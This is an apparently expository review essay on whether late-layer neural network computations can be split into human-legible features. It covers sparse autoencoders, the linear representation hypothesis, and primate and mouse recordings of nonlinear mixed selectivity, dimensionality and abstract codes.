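# Whether late-layer computations in neural networks can be decomposed into human-legible features

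## The question and the argument behind it

A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units, and it gets its behavior from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number inside it, but working out what the numbers mean is much harder. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to do this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. One intended use is monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning.

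The most popular tool for the first of these steps is the sparse dictionary, a learned list of directions. Adding up a few of these directions reconstructs the network's internal activity at any moment. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, meaning a property of the input, the situation or the coming output that the network represents internally. A feature is legible if a person can use words or simple rules to predict when it is active and what it does. For example, "this text is in Arabic" is a legible feature.

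Researchers have not settled whether the late layers of a neural network, roughly the last third, can be decomposed into human-legible features. In brain areas close to decisions, neuroscientists find cells whose responses don't break down into parts that people can name. If artificial networks develop a similar code, feature dictionaries may work worst in the layers that determine a network's output.

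### One prompt through a transformer

Claude, GPT and most other language models are transformers. They take in text and continue it one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the right next token is "8".

For every token in the prompt, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. A vector is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model). It is also an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, which is why researchers talk of directions. At the start, the stream at "webs" holds little more than the identity of that word. Each layer then adds to the streams in two stages. First, attention moves information between tokens, so the stream at "is" can receive information gathered at "legs" and "webs". Then neurons process each token separately. Each neuron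 takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the plainest case, negative totals become zero) and adds its output to the stream along a fixed direction. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "8" gets the highest score.

To answer "8", the model has to identify the animal, though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which locates this step in the intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found a "spider" direction active there, swapped it for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 similar two-step prompts, such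 swaps made the matching answer the top one 70% of the time. In the last few layers, which write the output, the readings switched to the token about to appear, so those layers need to be treated separately from the rest of the last third.

The experiment shows that at least one kind of abstract intermediate step is legible. It is also a favorable case, because the method can detect only concepts that a single vocabulary token can name.

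Research on both brains and neural networks often uses linear decoders. A linear decoder multiplies each number in an activity vector by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. This puts a flat boundary through the space of activity, with "spider" on one side and everything else on the other. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear decoder to model what a single downstream neuron can do with its inputs. The unembedding works in much the same way, but it computes one weighted sum per token and compares the totals instead of applying a threshold. A linear decoder cannot identify variables by itself, so a researcher has to know what to look for and supply labeled examples of it.

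### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse dictionaries are meant to supply the list of features to look for. Single neurons are poor candidates because they can be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

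The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. Let $x$ be an activity vector of $n$ numbers from one layer at one token. The SAE turns it into $m$ latents, the entries of its dictionary, with $m$ commonly 16 to 64 times $n$, and then rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\, d_j$$

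The left-hand formula is the encoder. It takes weighted sums of the activity, and the function ReLU sets negative results to zero, so that every latent $z_j$ is either off or positive. The right-hand formula is the decoder, in which each latent contributes its own direction $d_j$, scaled by how active the latent is. The two $b$ terms are constants. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

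$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents.

The problem is solvable only because of sparsity. Bricken and colleagues started from a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Infinitely many combinations of latent values rebuild the same vector of neuron activations, and only requiring nearly all the values to be zero can single out one combination.

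An SAE does not label the directions it finds. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. There are too many latents to do this by hand, so a language model usually does it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model compares texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that do not, and proposes a concept. A model then marks which texts contain that concept, and the latent's interpretability score is how well those marks match its actual activity. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When Anthropic's researchers increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers.

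All of this rests on assumptions about the code, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compresses into one equation, $f(x) = A\,z(x)$. Here $x$ stands for the input text and $f(x)$ for the activity it produces, $A$ is a fixed matrix whose columns are directions, and $z(x)$ is a list of non-negative feature values with at most $K$ of them above zero. Three claims are packed into that:

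- Activity is a sum. The vector for "spider" together with "a question about legs" is the vector for one plus the vector for the other, with no extra term for the combination.
- Few terms are active at any one token.
- Each term has a fixed direction. "Spider" points the same way whether the question concerns legs or venom, and only the length of the arrow changes.

These claims can fail separately, and some failures matter more than others. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that the fundamental claims are that features add and that a feature's intensity is represented by length. Researchers can adapt most existing work if some features need two or three dimensions instead of one, but if features do not add, Olah wrote, "it's back to the drawing board".

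*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the known exceptions of both sorts. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. Some recurrent networks, an older design, encode a token's position in the length of a vector, so different positions lie on concentric shells. These cases refute the strong hypothesis that all features are directions, but not the weak one that some are. Lee and colleagues also warn that the theorems people cite for linear codes in language models concern only the vector immediately before the unembedding, so whether earlier layers, including the other late ones, use linear codes has to be measured.

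### Three senses of "decomposed"

People who say they have decomposed a layer may mean that their dictionary reconstructs the layer's activity accurately, that they can describe each part, or that the parts explain what the network does. Bricken and colleagues wanted all of these. They asked for a good approximation of the activity, an account of when each feature is active, a matching account of its downstream effects, and evidence that the features cover a significant portion of what the layer does.

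A decomposition can succeed in one sense and fail in others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on it, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data. The paper gives a count of recovered directions for only one of those three, and it had matched just 3 of the 3,200. TopK, the fourth kind, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four kinds reproduced 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the rest 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. Random directions packed this tightly are hard to recover, and TopK's results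 suggest that the training method matters a good deal. Still, accurate reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has found the right features.

Describable parts do not prove that a decomposition is correct either. Using real activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with some components frozen at random values or held close to them. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the version that held directions near their random starting points only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so training could still determine up to 36% of each direction's squared length.

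In the most demanding sense, decomposing a computation means explaining what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with its reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model's predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A small share of the activity can also affect the output more than the rest does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which researchers split the representation of an unspoken step, such as "spider", into a word-linked part with about 10–15% of the variance and a remainder. Exchanging the word-linked part changed the model's answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. A dictionary that reproduced 85% of that variance might therefore have left out most of what determines the answer.

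The most ambitious attempts at explanation trace chains of features from prompt to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. They showed, for instance, that when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

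### The argument from neuroscience

The case against legible late layers runs as follows.

1. Brain areas close to decisions mix task variables nonlinearly, in high-dimensional codes.
2. Late layers of trained networks do the same.
3. Sparse dictionaries presuppose a different kind of code.
4. They therefore miss abstract, goal-relevant computation.
5. No better method could recover that computation in legible form.

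A task variable is something a task requires tracking, such as the stimulus, the rule in force or the current goal. Premise (1) has strong backing. Tye and colleagues describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex whose responses to combinations of these variables can't be reproduced by adding up separate responses to each one. They regard neurons that respond to only one variable as the exception in cortex. These exceptions are mostly found where sensory signals enter and where motor commands leave.

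The step from brains to networks in (2) is an analogy, and only measurements on networks can show whether it holds. It is also unclear which layers to measure. If the final few layers of a transformer, which predict the next token, resemble the brain's motor areas, then the counterpart of the prefrontal cortex is somewhat earlier in the network.

There is limited direct evidence for (3). *Projecting Assumptions*, a paper on the match between SAE designs and the concepts they can find, reports that SAEs fail to recover concepts when their design does not account for how many dimensions a concept occupies, or for the fact that no flat boundary separates it from the rest. It remains open whether the mixed codes of the prefrontal cortex are among these hard cases, since researchers built SAEs to deal with neurons that respond to many things. For (4) to hold, the computation that bears on goals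 must also be in the portion that dictionaries lose.

Premise (4) can be true while (5) is false, because a tool's failure may reflect only the limits of that tool. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) itself describes a new SAE, designed to account for the two troublesome properties, that found concepts older designs had missed. Sometimes the training data is at fault. Sharkey and colleagues mention SAEs trained on general text that had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, a variable that clearly bears on what a model is about to do. SAEs trained on chat-formatted data did have such latents.

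Researchers have also sometimes looked for the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear decoders for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which could have been mistaken for proof that the model used a nonlinear code. Decoders for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99%.

The amount of computation required is a harder obstacle to overcome. Olah noted that a dictionary of 13 million features included some for San Francisco's neighborhoods, while the model also had information about small coffee shops there. The rarest features may stay permanently out of reach unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient. But that limit would come from data and computing power, and it would apply to rare features whether or not they are abstract.

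Establishing (5) would require an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet. The argument would most likely be that, for some of what late layers compute, no description short enough for a person to use predicts when a feature is active and what it does. A linear decoder that reads such a variable with perfect accuracy would not refute this, since a person could have the decoder's several thousand weights and still not know what the variable is.

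## How neurons near decisions combine task variables

Most of the evidence for premise (1) comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that animals need for following rules and keeping things in mind. Neuroscientists use electrodes there to count each neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, while an animal performs a task, then work out how the firing rate depends on the task variables. The premise has two parts: neurons mix these variables nonlinearly, and the population's activity has many dimensions. Each part needs its own test, because a population can be full of nonlinear neurons and still have few dimensions.

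### The interaction test

In a task with two stimuli, A and B, and two contexts, 1 and 2, a neuron might fire 5 spikes per second for A in context 1, 15 for B in context 1, and 10 for A in context 2. If the effects of stimulus and context add, it should fire 20 spikes per second for B in context 2. A neuron that fires at 20 has linear mixed selectivity, because its response is the sum of one part for the stimulus and one for the context. If it fires at 30 or 8 instead, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity. A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of the variables, so its rate might change with the stimulus but stay the same in both contexts.

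To write this as an equation, let $s$ be the stimulus (−1 for A, +1 for B) and $c$ the context (−1 for 1, +1 for 2). The neuron's average rate is

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_s\,s + \beta_c\,c + \beta_{sc}\,sc$$

The four coefficients can fit any four averages exactly, so using the equation requires no assumptions about the neuron. The important coefficient is the last one, the interaction, which is zero for pure and linear mixed neurons. For the neuron that fires at 30, the interaction is (30 − 15 − 10 + 5)/4 = 2.5.

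Firing rates vary from trial to trial, so researchers test whether the interaction is larger than chance would produce. They usually use analysis of variance (ANOVA), which also handles variables with more than two values. Tye and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which the product term must improve predictions on trials not used to fit the model.

Nonlinear mixing doesn't require specialized circuitry. Suppose a neuron adds a stimulus input and a context input, and fires only above a threshold. If neither input reaches the threshold alone but both together do, the neuron responds only to the combination. Random wiring can produce many neurons that mix variables nonlinearly. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016), 99.9% of the 1,000 neurons in a simulated random network had a significant interaction between two task variables. The presence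 of interactions in a brain area is therefore weak evidence of what the area does, and their size and variety are more informative.

### What a decoder gains

Tye and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a mouse that smells an unfamiliar fruit on another mouse's breath. The smell suggests the fruit is safe, so the mouse should eat a banana after smelling banana and a strawberry after smelling strawberry. Let $s$ be the fruit in front of the mouse and $c$ the fruit on the other mouse's breath, each +1 or −1. The right rule is "eat if $s$ equals $c$".

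Suppose three neurons represent the situation with the code $(s,\; c,\; g \cdot sc)$, where each entry is one neuron's activity relative to its average. The first two neurons have pure selectivity, and $g$ sets how strongly the third responds to the combination of $s$ and $c$.

| $s$ | $c$ | Code with $g = 0$ | Code with $g = 0.5$ | Eat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) | yes |
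| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −0.5) | no |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −0.5) | no |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0.5) | yes |

Four conditions can be labeled "yes" or "no" in 2⁴ = 16 ways. With $g = 0$ the four points are the corners of a square in a plane, and a linear decoder can produce 14 of the 16 labelings. It fails on "$s$ equals $c$" and its opposite, which put "yes" and "no" on opposite diagonals. Suppose a decoder for "$s$ equals $c$" computes $w_s s + w_c c$ and answers "yes" above a threshold $\theta$. For the two matching conditions, $w_s + w_c$ and $-w_s - w_c$ must both exceed $\theta$. They sum to zero, so $\theta$ must be negative. The two mismatches require $w_s - w_c$ and $-w_s + w_c$ to be at most $\theta$. These also sum to zero, so $\theta$ cannot be negative, which is a contradiction.

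With $g = 0.5$, the corners lift out of the plane and form a tetrahedron. The decoder can now read the rule from the mixed neuron alone, and all 16 labelings are possible. Linear mixing would not have helped, because replacing the two pure neurons with neurons that respond to $s + c$ and $s - c$ only rotates the square. Such a rotation is still enough to make neurons polysemantic, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

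Without noise, any nonzero $g$ would be enough to decode "$s$ equals $c$", but with noise the size of $g$ matters. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 affects each neuron, a decoder for $s$ makes errors on about 2% of trials. A decoder for "$s$ equals $c$" makes errors on about 16% of trials when $g = 0.5$ and on 42%, close to guessing, when $g = 0.1$. So the number of dimensions researchers find depends partly on how weak an effect their recordings can detect.

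### The 2013 recordings

Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues published the best-known test of these ideas in *Nature* in 2013. Two monkeys saw two different objects, separated by a delay, and had to remember both objects and their order through a second delay. In recognition blocks, they then saw a test sequence and released a bar if it matched. In recall blocks, they saw three objects and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two tasks made 24 conditions. The team analyzed 237 neurons from the side of the prefrontal cortex.

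Many of these neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded when object C appeared first, more strongly in the recognition task than in the recall task. Another responded mostly when A or D appeared second, but only in the recall task and only after C. This description is awkward, but a person could use it to predict when the neuron fires.

The researchers then asked how much information the combinations carry by themselves. For each variable, such as the task type, they added noise to every neuron's data until its average firing rate was the same for all values of that variable, while preserving the differences among individual conditions. After this change, no neuron was selective for the task type in the ordinary sense, but a linear decoder reading the whole population could still identify the task. The decoder's accuracy started at chance and rose during the trial toward the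 level for the unaltered data. The identities of both objects could also still be decoded.

The arithmetic of averages helps explain the rise. If every neuron has the same average in both tasks, so does any weighted sum of neurons, and no linear decoder can classify every condition correctly. But it can classify all except one, if its output for that one is wrong by enough to balance the others. Before any object appears there are only two conditions, so one error leaves the decoder at chance, whereas with 24 conditions it can still classify 23 correctly.

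Twenty-four conditions can be labeled in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these labelings a linear decoder could produce reliably on trials it had not trained on, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. The maximum is 24, reached when the decoder can produce every labeling. Below the maximum, the measure is only a rough index. The flat code in the mouse example scores log₂ 14, or about 3.8, though its points occupy just two dimensions.

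During the delay after the second object, the prefrontal code reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, while simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same noise stayed below 8. However, the prefrontal code reached 24 only after the team enlarged the population by resampling. They made extra neurons from recorded ones by swapping the object labels so that, for example, a cell's response to A became a new cell's response to B. They checked that this did not add artificial dimensions, but the result is still an extrapolation to a larger population, and it assumes that cells with the swapped preferences exist. The number of conditions also capped the result, so the experiment cannot show how many dimensions prefrontal activity would occupy in a richer task.

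To connect dimensionality to behavior, the team compared the monkeys' correct and incorrect recall trials, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. On correct trials, dimensionality was close to 12, the maximum for that task. On error trials it dropped significantly, but the decoder identified both objects just as accurately, so the prefrontal cortex apparently still held the right objects. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but vanished when they subtracted the nonlinear part. This correlation suggests that the nonlinear part of the code matters for choosing an action as well as for storing information, though it does not prove that weaker mixing caused the mistakes.

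### Weaker and more orderly mixing

Other recordings have found far less nonlinear mixing. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to judge whether two squares, shown three seconds apart, had appeared in the same place. They tested each neuron for an interaction between a square's location and whether it came first or second. The test detected an interaction in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 neurons in the parietal cortex (4.4%), an area toward the back of the head that is also involved in such tasks. Because the test used a 5% significance level, about 5% of neurons with no interaction would have passed by chance. The parietal rate was no higher than that, and the prefrontal rate was only modestly higher. The interactions also did not differ appreciably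 between correct and error trials.

Part of the conflict may come from the tasks. Dang and colleagues looked for one kind of combination, while the 2013 experiment had three variables that neurons could combine. Dang and colleagues also found that the prefrontal interactions grew during a session as the monkeys learned where the squares tended to appear, which would fit with mixing that depends on what the animal is learning. The studies also used different measures. A small share of nonlinear neurons can raise the dimensionality of a population, as the single mixed neuron does in the mouse example. On error trials, Dang and colleagues compared interactions in single neurons, while Rigotti's team compared whole populations. Still, the disagreement counts against treating strong nonlinear mixing as a fixed property of the prefrontal cortex.

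Some prefrontal activity also separates into parts that are easy to name. Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in directing gaze and attention. Two monkeys performed two attention tasks and a memory task in each session. One direction in the population's activity distinguished attention from memory, and another distinguished the two kinds of attention. A further component reflected an interaction in which the code for position changed with the task. The electrodes mostly recorded small groups of neurons together, so the results are more informative about the population than about individual cells.

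A similar arrangement appeared in the parietal cortex of a paralyzed person who imagined or attempted movements. Separate groups of neurons represented different body parts, and within each group the side of the body and the choice between imagining and attempting were randomly mixed. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi et al., 2022) reviews this work, which describes the result as "partially mixed selectivity".

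Brain scans give a broader but less detailed view. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and each point of the image pools many neurons. In *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, Taylor and Xu (2024) scanned 13 people as they viewed eight categories of object, including faces, cars and chairs. In one task, participants looked for an object from the wrong category, and in the other they looked for an exact repeat. Taylor and Xu analyzed only blocks without a target, which looked the same in both tasks. They found moderate but significant interactions between category and task in both the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain, and the dorsal visual pathway, which runs up to the parietal cortex.

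The interactions took different forms. Changing the task shifted or rotated the whole pattern in the ventral areas but preserved the similarities between categories, whereas in the dorsal areas it changed those similarities. A significant interaction can therefore leave the relations among categories intact or rearrange them, and the test alone does not distinguish the two cases. The study did not examine the prefrontal cortex, but it shows that nonlinear mixing of tasks and stimuli also occurs in visual areas, where premise (1) gives little reason to expect much of it.

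### From the senses toward decisions

Testing whether codes change on the way to a decision requires comparing many brain areas during the same task. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, using recordings of about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the center of a screen. For blocks of trials at a time, the image appeared more often on one side, so it helped the mice to keep track of which side was more likely.

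The team first measured how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, including the side of the image, its contrast, the mouse's choice and its whisker movements. They then tested whether neurons within a region formed more distinct groups with similar response profiles than random data with the same overall spread. Neurons did so in only three regions, all in primary sensory areas, where signals from the eyes, ears and skin reach the cortex. Grouping weakened toward the cognitive end of an anatomical ranking of the regions (correlation −0.63). Groups reappeared when the team pooled neurons across the whole cortex, because regions differ from one another.

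They then measured dimensionality in two ways, using 16 conditions. One measure was the participation ratio, which takes account of how evenly activity spreads over its directions. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Dimensionality on this measure rose from sensory to cognitive regions, with a correlation of 0.75. The other measure, the number of separable labelings, as in the monkey study, showed no such contrast and was above 90% of its maximum in every region. Posani (2026), in *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, adds that separability is maximal in every region when the analysis counts only the information that region encodes.

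The code from the mouse example shows how both results can be right. Its participation ratio is 2.45 when $g = 0.5$ and 3 when $g = 1$, but a linear decoder can produce all 16 labelings in both cases. Even a weak combination can make a labeling possible, but the participation ratio also depends on how strong the combination is. In the mouse cortex, then, combinations are available to a decoder nearly everywhere, and variance spreads over more directions toward the cognitive end.

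Human brain scans show a trend in the same direction. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* (2018) found that reproducing the similarities among responses to images took fewer dimensions in early visual areas than in frontal and parietal networks.

*Nature* published the mouse results in 2026 under a revised title, but they have not ended the debate about specialized neurons. The team is now looking for the same pattern in humans, according to the Zuckerman Institute at Columbia University's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Older recordings may have made specialized neurons look more common than they are. Coauthor Liam Paninski argues in The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* that single-electrode studies can miss quieter neighboring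 cells that respond to a range of stimuli.

### What mixing costs

Nonlinear mixing makes more labelings possible, but Rigotti and colleagues also argue that it is fragile. A neuron that combines task variables is likely to combine them with things the experimenter does not control. Suppose the mixed neuron in the mouse example responds to $sc \cdot u$ instead of $sc$, where $u$ is an unrelated internal state that flips between +1 and −1. Its signal for "$s$ equals $c$" then averages out over trials, while the two pure neurons remain as informative as before. This fits the monkeys' error trials, in which the objects stayed decodable while the combinations weakened.

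*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues the opposite, that mixing protects a code against noise. In the same example, the closest conditions are 2 units apart when $g = 0$. When $g = 0.5$, they are 2.11 units apart, even after all activity is scaled down to keep its total squared size unchanged, so noise in the neurons' output is less likely to make one condition look like another. The two arguments concern different disturbances, since mixing helps against noise in the neurons' own firing but hurts when irrelevant signals enter before the variables are combined.

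Nonlinear mixing also makes generalization worse. Pure and linear mixed neurons respond to a change of stimulus in the same way in every context, so a decoder can apply what it learned in one context to another. With the code above, a decoder that learned $s$ only from conditions where $c = +1$ would get it backwards for $c = -1$ if $g$ were greater than 1. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analyzed a related trade-off in a model of randomly connected neurons. When each neuron responds to only a few inputs, the population separates similar situations well but responds less consistently to noisy versions of the same situation. In the realistic cases they examined, the best compromise was for a neuron to respond to about a tenth of inputs.

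The most basic limit on mixing variables is the number of possible combinations. $V$ two-valued variables give $2^V$ conditions, and separating them in every possible way takes roughly as many neurons, which is over a million for 20 variables. Tye and colleagues respond that the brain does not have to mix all the variables at once. If 10 of them matter for one task and the other 10 for another, two sets of $2^{10}$ neurons are enough, or 2,048 in total.

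This solution needs gating, a way to control which variables mix at a given time. Suitable wiring can provide it but may be hard for a brain to learn. Tye and colleagues propose two more flexible mechanisms. Rhythmic waves of electrical activity could make some groups of neurons more excitable together, so that they act as a unit for the current task. Chemicals called neuromodulators could also change which neurons take part, because neurons differ in the receptors they carry. The need for gating follows from the arithmetic, but the role of these two mechanisms is more speculative.

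If gating works like this, a neuron's response could be complicated across all of an animal's activities but have a short description within any one of them. To use that description, a person would have to know which variables the gate was letting through.

### Mixed in terms of which variables?

How the interaction test classifies a neuron depends on the variables the researcher chooses. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. The neuron is mixed if the variables are the two kinds of praise, but pure if the variable is the total amount of praise. Similarly, the mixed neuron in the mouse example is nonlinear in $s$ and $c$ but purely selective for "match", the variable the mouse needs.

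Vaccari and colleagues warn that because the word "variable" is vague, researchers can mistake a cell for selective when it also responds to things nobody has tested, or for mixed when it tracks one complex variable nobody has named. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* (2023), researchers recorded neurons in mice that had to compare a remembered cue with a visible one to choose left or right. The neurons that mixed these cues nonlinearly were selective for a single type of trial, so each can be described by naming its trial type.

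Researchers still dispute whether most mixing is this orderly. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* (2024) contrasts two of the leading accounts. One predicts arbitrary and diverse mixtures, which give downstream neurons the most flexibility. The other predicts that neurons encode intermediate variables useful for the task, such as the expected value of an action. The interaction test could be positive under either account. The mouse study found no groups among prefrontal neurons, which favors diversity, at least for the eight variables tested. Rigotti and colleagues also ruled out the simplest orderly code, in which each neuron responds to just one of the 24 conditions.

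High dimensionality does not settle this either, because a few variables can produce activity that spans more dimensions than there are variables. An essay in The Transmitter compares neural activity to an origami crane, which takes up three dimensions although it is folded from a two-dimensional sheet. The tetrahedron in the mouse example also has three dimensions, but two variables determine every point on it.

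This evidence supports a weaker form of premise (1) than the argument needs. Neurons near decisions combine variables nonlinearly, but how many do so depends heavily on the task, and neurons in visual areas do it as well. The codes are high-dimensional relative to the few conditions in each experiment. Whether dimensionality increases toward decisions depends on the measure. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the clearest case of a high-dimensional mixed code, a linear decoder could read out every variable the researchers had named.

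Tye and colleagues also give a reason why dimensionality may vary. A population benefits from representing every combination of variables when its future task is undetermined. A network trained on one task may need only a few specific combinations, so its code can stay low-dimensional even if the task requires nonlinear mixing. The count of separable labelings measures only what a downstream neuron could learn to read. The monkeys' task required a tiny fraction of the 16.8 million labelings that their prefrontal neurons made possible.

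## Abstract codes that generalize across conditions

Even if a downstream neuron can learn any labeling of the conditions, it often has to learn the required labeling from only some of them. Whether it then labels the remaining conditions correctly depends on how the activity patterns are arranged, and a code that separates every condition from every other can be the worst for this kind of generalization.

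If each of the four situations in the mouse example evoked an unrelated pattern across many neurons, a linear decoder could produce all 16 labelings when noise is low. But a decoder trained to report the fruit in front of the mouse, using only situations in which the other mouse's breath smells of banana, would fail to generalize. It would find a boundary between those two patterns, but the other two would lie at random on either side of it, so the decoder could only guess when the breath smells of strawberry. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used this argument in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* to distinguish the information a population carries from the format of that information.

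By their definition, a variable is in an abstract format if a linear decoder trained on it in some conditions also works in others. This happens when the variable shifts activity in nearly the same direction whatever the values of the other variables. A population could meet this definition by encoding only one variable, but the square code from the mouse example, with $g = 0$, encodes two in this format. It still does if the square is rotated so that every neuron responds to both.

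### Measuring abstraction in the mouse example

With $g$ above zero, the code $(s,\; c,\; g \cdot sc)$ is no longer a perfect square. To find the coding direction of $s$, subtract the pattern for $s = -1$ from the pattern for $s = +1$, separately for each value of $c$:

- For $c = +1$, the difference is $(1, 1, g) - (-1, 1, -g) = (2, 0, 2g)$.
- For $c = -1$, it is $(1, -1, -g) - (-1, -1, g) = (2, 0, -2g)$.

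The parallelism score is the cosine similarity of these two directions, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\frac{4 - 4g^2}{4 + 4g^2} = \frac{1 - g^2}{1 + g^2}$$

A score of 1 means the directions are identical, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. At $g = 0.5$, the score is 0.6.

Cross-condition generalization tests the same property with a decoder. A decoder for $s$ trained only on conditions with $c = +1$ gives the three neurons weights proportional to $(1, 0, g)$ and outputs "+1" when the weighted sum is positive. For $s = +1$, that sum averages $1 + g^2$ in the training context but only $1 - g^2$ in the other, because the third neuron's contribution becomes negative. The table gives the accuracies when each neuron has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The decoder in the last column was trained on all four conditions.

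| $g$ | Parallelism score of $s$ | Accuracy for $s$ in the context left out | Accuracy for "$s$ equals $c$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 97% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 91% | 84% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 98% |

The trade-off between generalization and the number of readable labelings is mild at intermediate values of $g$. At $g = 0.5$, the code is largely abstract for both $s$ and $c$, and a linear decoder can still produce all 16 labelings. Bernardi and colleagues call this a distorted square. In their simulations, a wide range of distortions made every labeling readable while keeping generalization high.

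The rule "$s$ equals $c$", however, has two coding directions with a cosine similarity of −0.6 at $g = 0.5$, so a decoder trained on the rule only in banana trials would be wrong on 91% of strawberry trials. The rule is easy to decode, but it is not encoded abstractly with respect to the fruit.

Reversed directions also occur in brains. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports recordings from people who pursued prey on a screen. A decoder trained to tell left from right using a person's own position scored 73% on the position of the prey they were chasing and 32% on the position of the prey they had not chosen. Guessing would give 50%, so the low score means that the neural population represented the unchosen prey's position along a similar axis, but reversed.

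A combination of variables can still generalize across other conditions. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that, in recordings from monkeys, decoders for an "exclusive or" variable, which has the same structure as the mouse's rule, generalized across sets of stimuli from the earliest stage of learning. The coding of shape became consistent across the sets only later. Whether a variable counts as abstract therefore depends on which other variables the researcher changes.

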